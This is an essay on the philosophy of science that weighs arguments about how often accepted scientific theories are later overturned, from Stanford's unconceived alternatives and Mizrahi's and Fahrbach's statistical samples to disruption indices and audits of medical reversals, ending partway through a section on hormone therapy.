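In the 1880s and 1890s, August Weismann held that only the material in the egg and sperm cells, which he called germ-plasm, passes to the offspring, and that changes to the rest of the body are never inherited. He had better evidence than Darwin or Galton, because biologists had begun to work out what the cell nucleus and its chromosomes do. Zou's *The Germ-Plasm* describes his 1892 book as combining his own theory with analyses of other biologists' experiments. To explain how one egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin, Weismann proposed that the germ-plasm breaks up as the embryo grows, so different cells end up with different parts of it. Stanford argues that Weismann believed this only because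 he could not think of another mechanism. In fact, nearly every cell keeps the full set of genes and uses some of them.

### How much the heredity case shows

Stanford's argument requires the missing alternatives to have had about as much support as the accepted theory. In his review of the book, Votsis objects that the three theories had little or no support. Stanford himself writes that, where someone had missed an alternative, "there simply was no available evidence". Two theories with no support are equally well supported, but such cases tell us little about a theory with a great deal of support. Weismann did predict that germ cells receive half of the parent cell's germinal material. But Edouard van Beneden had already identified this division, and Votsis complains that Stanford takes Weismann's word that the prediction came first.

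The alternative Darwin missed was also probably not as good by his own standards. He accepted that some acquired changes are inherited, which pangenesis explains easily but which is hard to explain if traits come only from shared hereditary material. Galton himself never wholly gave up pangenesis, partly because Darwin had accepted a report that guinea pigs could inherit acquired epilepsy. The supposed evidence for such inheritance, much of which later biologists rejected, may have kept Darwin from the alternative as much as any lack of imagination did.

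Novick and Scholl raise a different objection, that most biologists never believed pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it grouped the facts better than any earlier attempt, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino objected that the gemmules and each of their powers were unknowns. Both men wanted evidence for gemmules beyond their usefulness in explaining heredity. Darwin may have trusted an incomplete list of possible explanations, but most of his colleagues did not, so pangenesis should not count as an overturned consensus.

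Mizrahi denies that the decisive alternative was unconceived. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on plant hybrids in 1865 and published them in 1866, two years before Darwin published his theory of pangenesis. But Stanford's standard is whether the scientific community considered an alternative, and biologists largely ignored Mendel's paper until 1900. This seems the right standard for judging an inference by elimination, since a paper Darwin did not take into account could not make his list of alternatives more complete. The failure was one of communication, though, which better journals and search tools can reduce, whereas a general lack of imagination would be much harder to fix.

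### Hand-picked episodes and surviving content

Mizrahi mainly objects that Stanford picked his eight episodes to make a case, so we can't use them to estimate how often scientists miss a serious alternative. He also thinks the same episodes support an optimistic reading. Scientists had several accounts of inheritance at about the same time, and several of electricity, and one account prevailed in each field. A realist can say that scientists had a real choice and the best theory won. Mizrahi also traces the idea of evolution back to the ancient Greeks. Stanford had anticipated this kind of example and replied that conceiving of a later theory in an "abstract and general way" is not enough. Mizrahi answers, fairly, that Stanford gives no rule for how specific the earlier idea must be.

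Stanford did hand-pick his examples, and he concedes that his list is fairly short. But sampling theories at random would hardly solve the problem, because historians can show that a theory had an unconceived alternative only after somebody has conceived it. If a theory still stands, nobody can tell whether it has no such alternative or whether nobody has thought of one yet. A random sample would therefore give, at best, a minimum for how often theories have unconceived alternatives.

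Another reply accepts that scientists miss alternatives but denies that this does much harm. Anjan Chakravartty argues that a realist who can answer the old induction can answer the new one in the same way. If the theory that replaces ours keeps most of what ours got right, overlooking it did little harm. Saatsi gives the example of general relativity, which was an unconceived alternative to Newtonian mechanics but is so closely related to it that we can see what Newton got right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise holds that the new induction works, if at all, only together with the old one.

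The reply suits physics better than heredity. Geneticists kept Weismann's claim that offspring inherit through the germ cells but dropped his claim that the germ-plasm breaks up during development. Nothing much like Darwin's gemmules survived. Someone in 1892 would have struggled to tell which of Weismann's claims to trust, which is the problem of hindsight that Stanford raised against selective realism.

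### Whether scientists now search better

Peter Godfrey-Smith replied in 2008 that a community can search well even if its members are no more inventive than Darwin was. Science now has far more people, and they exchange information much faster. Michael Devitt claims more broadly that we have become much better at finding out about unobservable things.

Stanford answers that a moderate improvement would not be enough. Scientists would need to have examined nearly all the serious possibilities, or at least enough of them that the rest could safely be ignored. He doubts that faster communication helps, because in Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities it brings agreement sooner but also makes agreement on a wrong theory more likely. He also argues that three changes in how science works have made communities worse at finding new theories:

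1. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most researchers lived on private wealth, patronage or another occupation. Professional scientists came to depend on their colleagues' opinion of their work for a living.
2. After the Second World War, governments began to pay for specific projects that panels of scientists had reviewed. Researchers now had to persuade their peers before starting the work as well as after finishing it.
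3. As projects grew larger, junior researchers increasingly worked on their seniors' programmes. A senior scientist who gambles on an unorthodox idea also puts the juniors' careers at risk.

Some of his evidence is numerical. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD first led a grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. In a survey of applicants to the National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed that the foundation was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research. In an experiment published in 2000, reviewers gave higher ratings to fictitious studies that favoured conventional treatments than to equally strong ones that favoured unorthodox treatments.

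This is good evidence that young researchers control a smaller share of the money and that reviewers prefer familiar conclusions, but only indirect evidence about how many new theories scientists think of, which none of these studies counted. The reviewers' preference may be partly reasonable, since before anyone looks at the new study, an unorthodox treatment can be less likely to work than an orthodox one. Stanford admits it is hard to weigh these changes against the greater size and diversity of modern science. He also thinks today's communities are almost certainly better at testing theories than earlier ones.

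If he is right about both, a low recent reversal rate is hard to interpret. Better testing would lower the rate by stopping false claims before they become a consensus, but conservative funding would also lower it by leaving a false consensus unchallenged for longer.

### Which fields are most exposed

Stanford thinks the danger is greatest in what he calls remote domains, where the causes are too small, too fast, too slow or too far away for us to perceive. He expects many, perhaps all, fundamental theories to be vulnerable. Dark energy is a plausible current example. Cosmologists posit it to explain why the expansion of the universe is speeding up, but they have not isolated it or manipulated it to see what changes.

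Novick and Scholl accept that inference to the best explanation is unreliable in the way Stanford describes, but argue that biologists try not to rely on it. They distinguish three claims about a cause: that it exists, that it can produce a certain effect, and that it did produce it in a given case. Biologists ask for evidence for the first two claims that does not depend on how much the cause would explain.

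In the 1910s Calvin Bridges studied rare fruit flies born when the mother's two X chromosomes failed to separate, leaving some eggs with both and others with neither. Offspring that got both X chromosomes from the mother and none from the father showed all of her sex-linked traits and none of his. Offspring that got their only X from the father showed the reverse. These exceptional flies had the same parents as the ordinary ones and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from, and Bridges could check the chromosomes under a microscope. This was close to a controlled experiment, and many geneticists considered it the most definitive proof that chromosomes carry genes.

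Oswald Avery's group went further in 1944. They extracted DNA from a disease-causing strain of pneumonia bacteria, added it to a harmless strain, and found that the harmless bacteria acquired the other strain's outer capsule and passed it on to their descendants. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. The group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA also stopped the effect, and later extracts still worked with no more than 0.02% protein. In 1954 one critic was still suggesting that the DNA only protected a protein that caused the change. The case for DNA still relied partly on ruling out alternatives, but the remaining ones were few and specific enough to test.

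An experiment like this can show that one thing causes another before anyone knows how. The DNA extract would still have transformed the bacteria even if nobody could have imagined the mechanism. The new induction is therefore a much weaker argument against measured effects than against explanations of them.

Scientists can be wrong about what actually caused something even when they can experiment on the proposed cause. Stanford thinks it is safe to extend a known cause to new cases of the same kind, as when geologists explain fossils by processes they can recreate in a laboratory. Novick and Scholl disagree, because a different cause, perhaps an unknown one, could have left the same traces. For some time biologists presumed that DNA was the only basis of heredity. Recent work challenges this by attributing some inheritance to epigenetic marks, but it does not cast doubt on what Avery's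 group found DNA could do.

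## Counting theories by random sample and by the growth of science

If hand-picked cases cannot give a reversal rate, theories could be sampled at random instead. In *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction*, the philosopher Seungbae Park (2011) accuses the induction's defenders of biased statistics, because Laudan's examples all date from before 1900. Science grew so much in the twentieth century that a fair sample would consist mostly of twentieth-century theories, and Park thinks most of their central terms, such as "electron", "neutrino" and "DNA", refer to real things. He considers the abandoned theories few by comparison, like a cup of salty water poured into a freshwater lake.

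This may be right about the average, but an average over all periods can mislead. Suppose a fifth of all theories date from before 1950, and scientists have abandoned 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The share abandoned overall is 20%, which describes neither group. We also can't tell from these figures whether most of the later theories have survived because they are better or because they are newer.

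### Forty entries at a time

Mizrahi took a random sample of theories in a 2013 paper, *The Pessimistic Induction: A Bad Argument Gone Too Far*. He found 124 entries on theories in reference works, picked 40 with a random number generator, and sorted them by whether scientists now accept, reject or still debate them. He did the same for 40 laws. The philosopher K. Brad Wray called this work preliminary, so Mizrahi drew another sample in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", and took 40 of the 1,046 entries he found.

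| Sample of 40 | Accepted | Abandoned | Debated | Plausible share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories | 29 | 6 | 5 | 7% to 29% |
| Laws | 28 | 5 | 7 | 5% to 26% |
| Posits | 32 | 3 | 5 | 3% to 20% |

The last column is a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the sampling. Even if we count the debated theories as failures, the share of failures is 11 in 40, with an interval of 16% to 43%. Laudan's ratio implies 86%, which is clearly wrong for theories that appear in these reference works.

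Mizrahi thinks this defeats the pessimistic meta-induction, because the argument needs most past theories to have failed. But that threshold is too high. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, imagines that each scientific field holds one theory at a time. If every field had replaced its theory once, only half of all theories, past and current, would have failed, yet no field would still hold its original theory. On the same assumption, Mizrahi's 6 abandoned and 29 accepted theories amount to about one replacement for every five fields.

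Fahrbach distinguishes a strong pessimistic induction, which predicts that most current theories will fail, from a weak one, which predicts that a significant fraction will. His illustrative figures are 90% and 20%. Mizrahi's sample of theories rules out a 90% failure rate but not a 20% one. A one-in-five chance of failure would still matter a good deal to anyone relying on a particular theory.

### Problems with sampling from reference works

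Editors compile a dictionary of chemistry for people studying chemistry now. They include phlogiston and caloric, but less famous failed theories have little chance of being included. The sample therefore favours theories that survived, by an amount that nobody has measured. It would be fairer to sample entries from an encyclopaedia printed in 1900 or 1950 and trace what has happened to them since.

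The ages of the theories matter as well. If theories faced a constant risk of being overturned, and half were overturned within 200 years, then 15% of those accepted 47 years ago would have been overturned by now, which is the share Mizrahi found. His count could therefore come from a science in which nearly all theories last, or from one in which most eventually fail but many are still young.

The coding is also open to dispute. Mizrahi's 2013 paper lists the Higgs field as abandoned, although physicists had announced the discovery of the associated particle in 2012. It lists Kepler's law as accepted, although planets obey it only approximately because they disturb each other's orbits. In the later sample, "epigenesis" counts as abandoned, but the word means that an embryo forms its structures gradually, which biologists still believe. "Jumping genes" count as debated, though Barbara McClintock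 won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Reclassifying one theory changes a category's share by 2.5 percentage points. Most of these mistakes work against Mizrahi, so correcting them would make his results slightly more optimistic.

A more serious problem is that many of the accepted posits are closely related. They include the ion, the radical ion, the ion pair, counterions and the ion atmosphere, and also "resonance" and "mesomerism", which are two names for the same idea. Forty related entries provide less information than forty independent ones, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows. Other accepted posits, such as oxidation and ionization energy, are processes or quantities that chemists routinely observe or measure, and anti-realists mostly don't dispute them.

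Mizrahi's other evidence is weaker. He took 50 search results for "posit" from life-science articles published since 1982 and found 32 things that scientists currently posit, and a similar search in physics gave 42. He points out that both numbers exceed the 12 entries on Laudan's list. But he could have found more by reading more results, and scientists writing recent articles naturally discuss what their colleagues believe now. He also counts the multiverse as a current posit in the physics results but as debated in the dictionary sample.

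Mizrahi also tracked how often words appear in the JSTOR archive of journals. "Oxygen" became far more common than "phlogiston", and since 1995 more than half of physics articles each year have contained the word "field". But he chose each pair knowing which idea had won, and physicists also use "field" to mean an area of research. He argues that if the history of science were a graveyard of theories, no theoretical posit would have dominated its subject for two centuries. That does not follow, because most theories could fail while a few lasted that long.

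### Most scientific work is recent

Fahrbach approaches the record differently. He thinks we should measure the history of science by the amount of work done and not by the number of years. As a rough measure of work he uses journal articles, whose yearly number has doubled every 15 to 22 years for about three centuries. The share of all work that falls in the last T years then follows from the doubling time d:

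1. If the number of articles published per year doubles every d years, it is proportional to 2^(t/d) in year t.
2. Adding up all the years to the present, S, gives a total proportional to 2^(S/d).
3. The total up to T years ago is proportional, by the same constant, to 2^((S − T)/d).
4. Dividing the earlier total by the present one gives 2^(−T/d), the share of work that is more than T years old. The share done in the last T years is therefore 1 − 2^(−T/d).

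With a doubling time of 20 years, 60 years is three doublings. One eighth of all work is older than that, and the remaining 87.5% is more recent. The result does not depend much on the exact doubling time:

| Doubling time | Last 20 years | Last 60 years | Last 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 69% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 15 years | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| 20 years | 50% | 87.5% | 97% |
| 22 years | 47% | 85% | 96% |

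The 12-year figure comes from Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, who add that 80 to 90% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now. The formula assumes that growth continues at a steady rate. Derek de Solla Price, who first measured this growth, predicted in 1963 that it would level off, but Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science*, conclude that he was wrong. Direct counts are also consistent with the formula. According to Fahrbach's sources, about 3 million articles had been published by 1915, at most 5% of the 60 to 80 million published by 2010.

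All the theories on Laudan's list were abandoned during that first 5%. Fahrbach redraws the timeline so that equal lengths represent equal amounts of scientific work, and the familiar scientific revolutions then appear close together at one end. He finds that practically none of the best theories changed in the last 50 to 80 years. His examples of these stable theories include evolution, the conservation of mass-energy, the germ theory of infectious disease and the existence of past ice ages.

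These examples have the same bias as the dictionaries, because a list of today's best theories cannot include one that scientists have since rejected. To avoid this bias, we would need a list of the theories that seemed best in 1940 or 1950. A geologist would probably have listed the claim that continents do not move sideways, and a physicist the claim that nature treats left and right alike. Scientists overturned both claims between 1956 and the end of the 1960s. Fahrbach could answer that neither claim had passed many severe tests, which is certainly true of the second. He also allows for one or two exceptions. But he admits that "most successful" is vague and that he relies on an intuitive understanding of it. If we decide how successful a theory was only after it fails, the claim that the most successful theories are stable becomes almost impossible to refute.

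Fahrbach has a better argument that avoids some of this vagueness. He looks at what scientists now believe in the fields Laudan chose, since Laudan chose them for a different purpose. The successors of phlogiston, the crystalline spheres, electrical effluvia, circular inertia and both theories of heat have all been stable for decades, most for much longer. Fahrbach concedes that the theory of humours and the vital forces have no clear successors to check.

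### Whether scientists in 1890 could have said the same

Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, replies that earlier generations could have built a similar argument, and that it is hubris to think our own theories are immune. The formula supports his first point because it contains no date. With a steady doubling time of 20 years, a scientist in 1890 could have said that 87.5% of all scientific work had been done since 1830, and one in 1950 could have said the same of the period since 1890. Both would later have seen important theories rejected.

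One of Fahrbach's two replies in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* is that earlier scientists lacked half of his evidence. He relies on recent stability as well as recent growth, and they had no such stability to cite, since Laudan's examples of abandoned theories are spread fairly evenly over the time before 1900. This reply works well for 1890. Scientists had given up caloric, fixed species and the miasma theory of disease in the previous 60 years, so nobody could honestly have reported that the best theories had stopped changing.

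It works less well for 1950. A physicist looking back 60 years would have seen the ether abandoned and relativity and quantum mechanics introduced. But Fahrbach leaves fundamental physics out of his own claim, partly because quantum theory and relativity conflict. If we also leave it out of the record before 1950, that record shows much less upheaval, and an optimist of the time could have pointed to evolution, cells, germs and the chemical elements, all of which have lasted. The optimist would probably also have included the theory that continents are fixed, which geologists rejected within twenty years.

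Fahrbach also replies that Wray's argument begs the question. The later failure of theories accepted in 1900 is evidence about current theories only if our situation is relevantly similar to that of 1900, which is what the two sides disagree about. He asks us to imagine the year 2200, with hundreds of new kinds of instrument and measurements precise to dozens of decimal places. Most people would agree that the failure of phlogiston theory had no bearing on theories that had survived such tests. So some difference in evidence must be large enough to block the inference, though Fahrbach accepts that there is no agreed theory of confirmation to determine how large, and leaves the judgment to intuition.

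The philosopher Florian Müller objects that more work does not bring proportionally more success, because research has diminishing returns. How much this matters depends on how fast the returns diminish. Suppose a theory's degree of success grows with the logarithm of the total work, so that each doubling of work adds the same amount. With a doubling time of 20 years, there have been fifteen doublings since about 1725, three of them in the last 60 years. Those 60 years account for only 20% of the growth in success since 1725, although they contain 87.5% of the work. If Fahrbach's timeline were scaled by success instead of work, periods of equal length would again count equally. Müller also complains that the optimists never explain why today's level of success should rule out refutation, and so put off the test of their claim to the future.

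### Whether later theories are better supported

Fahrbach's later paper deals with part of this problem by describing the evidence itself. He admits that more research need not produce better-supported theories. A field may have no good theory to test, or lack the computing power to draw predictions from the one it has. The data may be spread thinly over many small theories, as in much of psychology. Scientists also seldom set out to retest a theory they already accept.

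He replies to the last difficulty that scientists test accepted theories anyway while doing other research. Geologists had mostly accepted plate tectonics by the end of the 1960s. From the 1980s they used GPS and similar methods to work out how the plates move, and the measurements could have shown that the plates do not move. Chemists had recorded 75 million substances by 2013, and each new one was a weak test of the periodic table. Physicists do sometimes test an accepted claim directly. In 2005 two teams checked E = mc² to within 0.00004%, about 55 times more precisely than the previous best test, in 1991.

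These cases are a good answer to Müller where they apply, because new instruments can produce better evidence than any amount of earlier work could have. They apply best to claims that many different methods can test. Seventy million substances add little support for a theory of the elements if a false theory would have passed nearly all the same tests.

Park adds that scientists in different fields now check each other's theories, which he calls "neighbor constraint". A geologist who denied that the sea floor spreads would leave physicists unable to explain the magnetic stripes in its rocks. If a scientist has three equally good theories, one of which is true, and a neighbouring science correctly rules out another, the chance of picking the true one at random rises from a third to a half. But the neighbouring science can be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the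 earth's loss of heat that it was probably no more than about 100 million years old, and many geologists shortened their timescales to fit, although the earth is in fact about 4.5 billion years old.

Park also argues that a longer list of abandoned theories is better evidence that the present ones are true, because people learn from their mistakes. But an optimist who accepted this could also cite a short list as evidence that scientists rarely err. The optimist could then draw the same conclusion from any record, so the record would not be evidence for it.

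Fahrbach invites his critics to look for recently abandoned theories that once had strong support, and suggests searching textbooks from the 1960s to 1980s. He reports one small check of this kind, in which the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield compared seven astronomy textbooks written over four decades and found that they largely agreed about the thermal history of the universe. A larger study, with the theories chosen before anyone checked whether they had survived, would avoid most of the faults in Mizrahi's samples.

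### Disruptive papers

Researchers who study citations have tried to measure the pace of change across the whole literature. Their usual tool is the disruption index, or CD index, which rests on the idea that after a real breakthrough people stop citing what came before it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, define it for later papers published within a set period, often five years:

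CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when none cites the references. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 25, the index is (10 − 5)/(10 + 5 + 25), or 0.125.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had fallen over several decades. Holst and colleagues attributed the decline to faulty records. A paper with no listed references automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, and a fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have some.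 Such records became rarer over time, and when they removed all papers scoring 1, the decline almost disappeared.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' main dataset was worse, because a fifth of the records they could match were not research and it included 456 *For Dummies* guides. After removing every item without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also counted nearly 100 studies that report a decline, some of which do not use citations. Faulty records therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole trend.

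A different criticism is that R tends to rise even if science does not change, because reference lists have grown longer. If R doubles to 50 in the example above, the index falls from 0.125 to 0.077. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this effect alone is enough to push the index towards zero. Park and colleagues answer that the decline persists in a version of the index without R, while a comparison network with randomly rearranged citations shows no decline on that version, but the dispute continues. According to *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026), an alternative index by Huang and Xie is much better at identifying prize-winning breakthroughs, but can misclassify incremental papers as disruptive.

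Even a perfect version of the index would not measure reversals. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that it depends on citation habits rather than on papers' content, and questions whether it captures paradigm shifts. Authors who discuss the overthrow of a theory may well cite both the old work and the new, which lowers the new paper's score. The average score could also fall while the pace of change stayed steady. If scientists produced the same number of revolutionary papers every year while total output doubled every 20 years, the revolutionary share would fall by about 90% between 1945 and 2010.

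Fahrbach and Stanford would both expect fewer upheavals per paper, Fahrbach because he thinks the best theories are now right, and Stanford because he thinks cautious funding discourages challenges to them. The average index can't distinguish between these explanations, but differences between fields may help. Park and colleagues cite several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields, such as artificial intelligence and fetal surgery. Fahrbach also considers projecting failures field by field. This seems wiser than applying one rate to all of science, since the periodic table is much more likely to survive than last year's methods in a new field.

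## Retests of established medical practices

Projecting failures field by field requires a field whose members retest what they already accept, and medicine comes closest. Doctors adopt many treatments on partial evidence, and researchers later test some of them in randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the treatment or a comparison. A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an existing practice is no better than a lesser or earlier standard of care. Claims about treatments are also easier to score than claims about the ether, because judging whether "this drug prevents heart attacks" is true does not require a theory of how words refer.

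### Highly cited claims of benefit

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, began with 115 articles from 1990 to 2003 with more than 1,000 citations each. Forty-nine were original studies of whether a treatment or preventive measure works, and 45 of those reported that it did. He then looked for other studies of the same question that were of similar or larger size, or better designed.

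Other research contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%) and showed that another 7 (16%) were too strong. It replicated 20 (44%), and the remaining 11 (24%) were largely unchallenged. Ioannidis classed a claim as too strong if the later studies found at most half the original reduction in risk, or if the benefit turned out to be brief or limited to certain patients.

With so few studies, chance alone means the true contradiction rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The seven contradicted studies also cover only four treatments, because three are about vitamin E and two about hormone therapy. Similarly, six of the 20 replicated studies are about lowering cholesterol. Leaving out the 11 claims that nobody had properly retested raises the share contradicted to 21%.

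Recent claims had also had less time to be contradicted or weakened. When Ioannidis checked, later research had done this to the findings of 8 of the 23 randomised trials from 1990–1995, but only 1 of the 16 from 1996 onwards. The design of the original study mattered even more. Later research had contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 claims from non-randomised studies, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomised trials. The trials with contradicted or weakened findings had a median of 624 participants, compared with a median of 2,165 for the others.

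How often a paper was cited seems to have made little difference to whether its claims held up. Ioannidis matched each highly cited paper with a less-cited one from the same journal and year, and 10 of the 38 positive claims in the less-cited group were contradicted or too strong.

### Trials of practices already in use

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) looked at practices already in use, whereas a highly cited paper may describe a treatment that few doctors have adopted. The researchers read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 1,344 about a medical practice. Of these, 981 tested a new practice and 363 tested an established one. Of the 363, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive.

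Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, also counted reversals in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They included only randomised trials. For each apparent reversal, they looked for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies of a question. They dropped 19 reversals that a review had refuted, which left 396. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied similar methods to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals.

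| Audit | Studies of a practice | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share of all studies | Share of tests of established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues (cancer) | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

The first two audits nearly agree in the fifth column but differ widely in the last, probably because they defined "established" differently. Prasad's team put 27% of their studies in that class, and Herrera-Perez's team put 54%. Herrera-Perez's team accepted any practice that appeared in guidelines or that doctors demonstrably used outside trials, even if few did. A broader definition is likely to include more treatments that turn out well, which lowers the rate.

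The 396 reversals also include practices that never had a consensus behind them. One is giving vitamin A to newborn babies in Africa. A trial of nearly 23,000 infants in Ghana found that this did not reduce deaths. One expert group had supported the practice, but the World Health Organization had judged the evidence too weak to recommend it. Each of the 396 is a trial, so the same practice can be counted more than once. Coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart appears twice in the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe.

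Some of the reversals rest on inconclusive trials. A British trial offered yearly mammograms to women from about the age of 40 and followed them for more than ten years. The death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower in that group, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. A stricter count would include only the 209 reversals that a systematic review had confirmed, or 13% of the tests of established practice. For the other reversals, the review was inconclusive or the team found no review.

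### Why 40% of tested practices is not 40% of medicine

The 363 tests in the 2013 audit were not a fair sample of what doctors do. Trials are expensive, and ethics committees generally want real doubt about which treatment is better, so nobody is going to compare insulin with no insulin in children with type 1 diabetes, for example. The audit therefore does not support the claim in Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective.

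The effect of this selection can be large. Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices. Doctors doubt 200 of them, and half of those don't work. Of the other 800, 5% don't work. In all, 140 practices, or 14%, are ineffective. If researchers test 150 of the doubted practices and 50 of the others, they should expect to reverse about 78 of the 200 they test, or 39%.

In the 2013 figures, new practices did better than existing care in 756 of 981 studies (77%), while established practices did better than a lesser standard in only 138 of 363 (38%). The gap probably arises because researchers retest practices they already doubt, and because successful trials of new products have a better chance of appearing in a leading journal. It would be very odd if treatments already in use were half as likely to work as untried ones.

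There are also reasons to worry about practices that nobody tests. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% of their recommendations had the highest grade of evidence, and 46.0% had the lowest, expert opinion. Companies have little reason to retest a product that is selling well. According to Haslam and colleagues, industry helped pay for 78% of cancer trials over a comparable period but only 41% of the trials that reversed a practice. The 40% figure probably still overstates the share of all practices that don't work, but the audits don't show by how much.

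### Following recommendations forward

A better design is to take a set of recommendations from one date, before anyone knows how they will fare, and track them. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) did this for 11 American heart guidelines published between 1998 and 2007. They took all 619 "class I" recommendations, which tell doctors to carry out a procedure or give a treatment, and looked for each one in the next version of the guideline.

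The next version retained 495 recommendations (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). Omissions are hard to interpret, since a panel may drop advice because it is wrong or because every doctor already follows it. A downgrade may only mean that "should" became "may". Outright reversals therefore made up at most 9.2% of the recommendations, unless some of the omissions were unannounced reversals.

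The panels had given all 619 recommendations their strongest endorsement. They later retained 90.5% of those supported by several randomised studies, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or only observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion.

The rate in digestive medicine looks lower still. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 129 guidelines with at least two versions between 1990 and 2019. They counted a reversal only if the latest version advised against something an earlier version had recommended, without offering a replacement. They found 11 reversals in 10 guidelines. A guideline usually contains many recommendations, so the share of recommendations reversed must be much smaller than 10 in 129. Some of the 11 also look more like refinements. For example, American liver specialists listed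 morbid obesity as a reason not to transplant a liver in 2005, but only as a reason for caution in 2013.

Guidelines show which practices experts have rejected, and such a rejection is closer to an overturned consensus than a single negative trial is. But experts can be slow to abandon a claim. Tatsioni (2007) examined how writers kept defending vitamin E as protection against heart disease after large trials had contradicted it. Untested recommendations can also survive indefinitely, so these low rates may understate how often the advice is wrong.

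### How long reviews and conclusions last

Systematic reviews go out of date much faster than guidelines reverse themselves. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published from 1995 to 2005. New evidence important enough to call for an update appeared after a median of 5.5 years. For 23% of the reviews it appeared within two years, and for 7% it already existed when the review came out.

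The threshold for needing an update was low. A review needed updating if a main result gained or lost statistical significance, if the size of an effect changed by half, or if researchers learned of a new harm or an important caveat. This included cases where a treatment worked better than the review had concluded. These changes are mostly refinements, and doctors who follow an out-of-date review may still choose the right treatment.

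Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, covered a much longer period. They collected 474 conclusions from articles about cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999, and a panel of experts judged each one as of 2000. The panel considered 285 (60%) still true, 91 (19%) obsolete and 98 (21%) false. Clough, in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, describes the obsolete conclusions as "still true but obsolete", which would mean the panel rejected only about a fifth of the 474.

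Poynard and colleagues put the half-life of truth at 45 years, but the reported figures do not fit a steady rate of decay. A steady rate would leave 46% of conclusions standing after 50 years, while Clough gives the figure as 26%. Only articles from the late 1940s could be 50 years old by 2000, so the end of the survival curve depends on a small group of articles from an early period of liver research.

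Their most surprising result is that conclusions reached with better methods were no more likely to last. After 20 years, 87% of conclusions from non-randomised studies survived, as did 85% of those from randomised trials, but only 57% of those from meta-analyses, which combine the numbers from several studies. This conflicts with the findings of Ioannidis and Neuman's team. Ioannidis suggests that researchers are more likely to probe famous non-randomised studies than ordinary ones, which could mean that many weak conclusions in liver research survived because nobody checked them. The age of the evidence may also matter, since early meta-analyses often had only small trials to combine.

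Among randomised trials, an estimated 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones.

### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1940s, doctors began giving hormones to postmenopausal women to delay some effects of ageing. In the 1970s researchers linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the lining of the womb, and doctors added progesterone to offset the risk. Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that hormone treatments were the most commonly prescribed medications by the 1990s.

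Hormone therapy after the menopause appealed partly because it seemed to protect the heart. This was biologically plausible, since heart attacks are uncommon in women before the menopause, when oestrogen levels are high. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 American women, reported 44% fewer coronary events among those who took hormones. Millions of women were encouraged to start, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine*. In 1995 a randomised trial of 875 women found that hormones improved the levels of cholesterol-carrying particles and of a clotting protein in the blood, and the investigators inferred that a major clinical benefit should follow.

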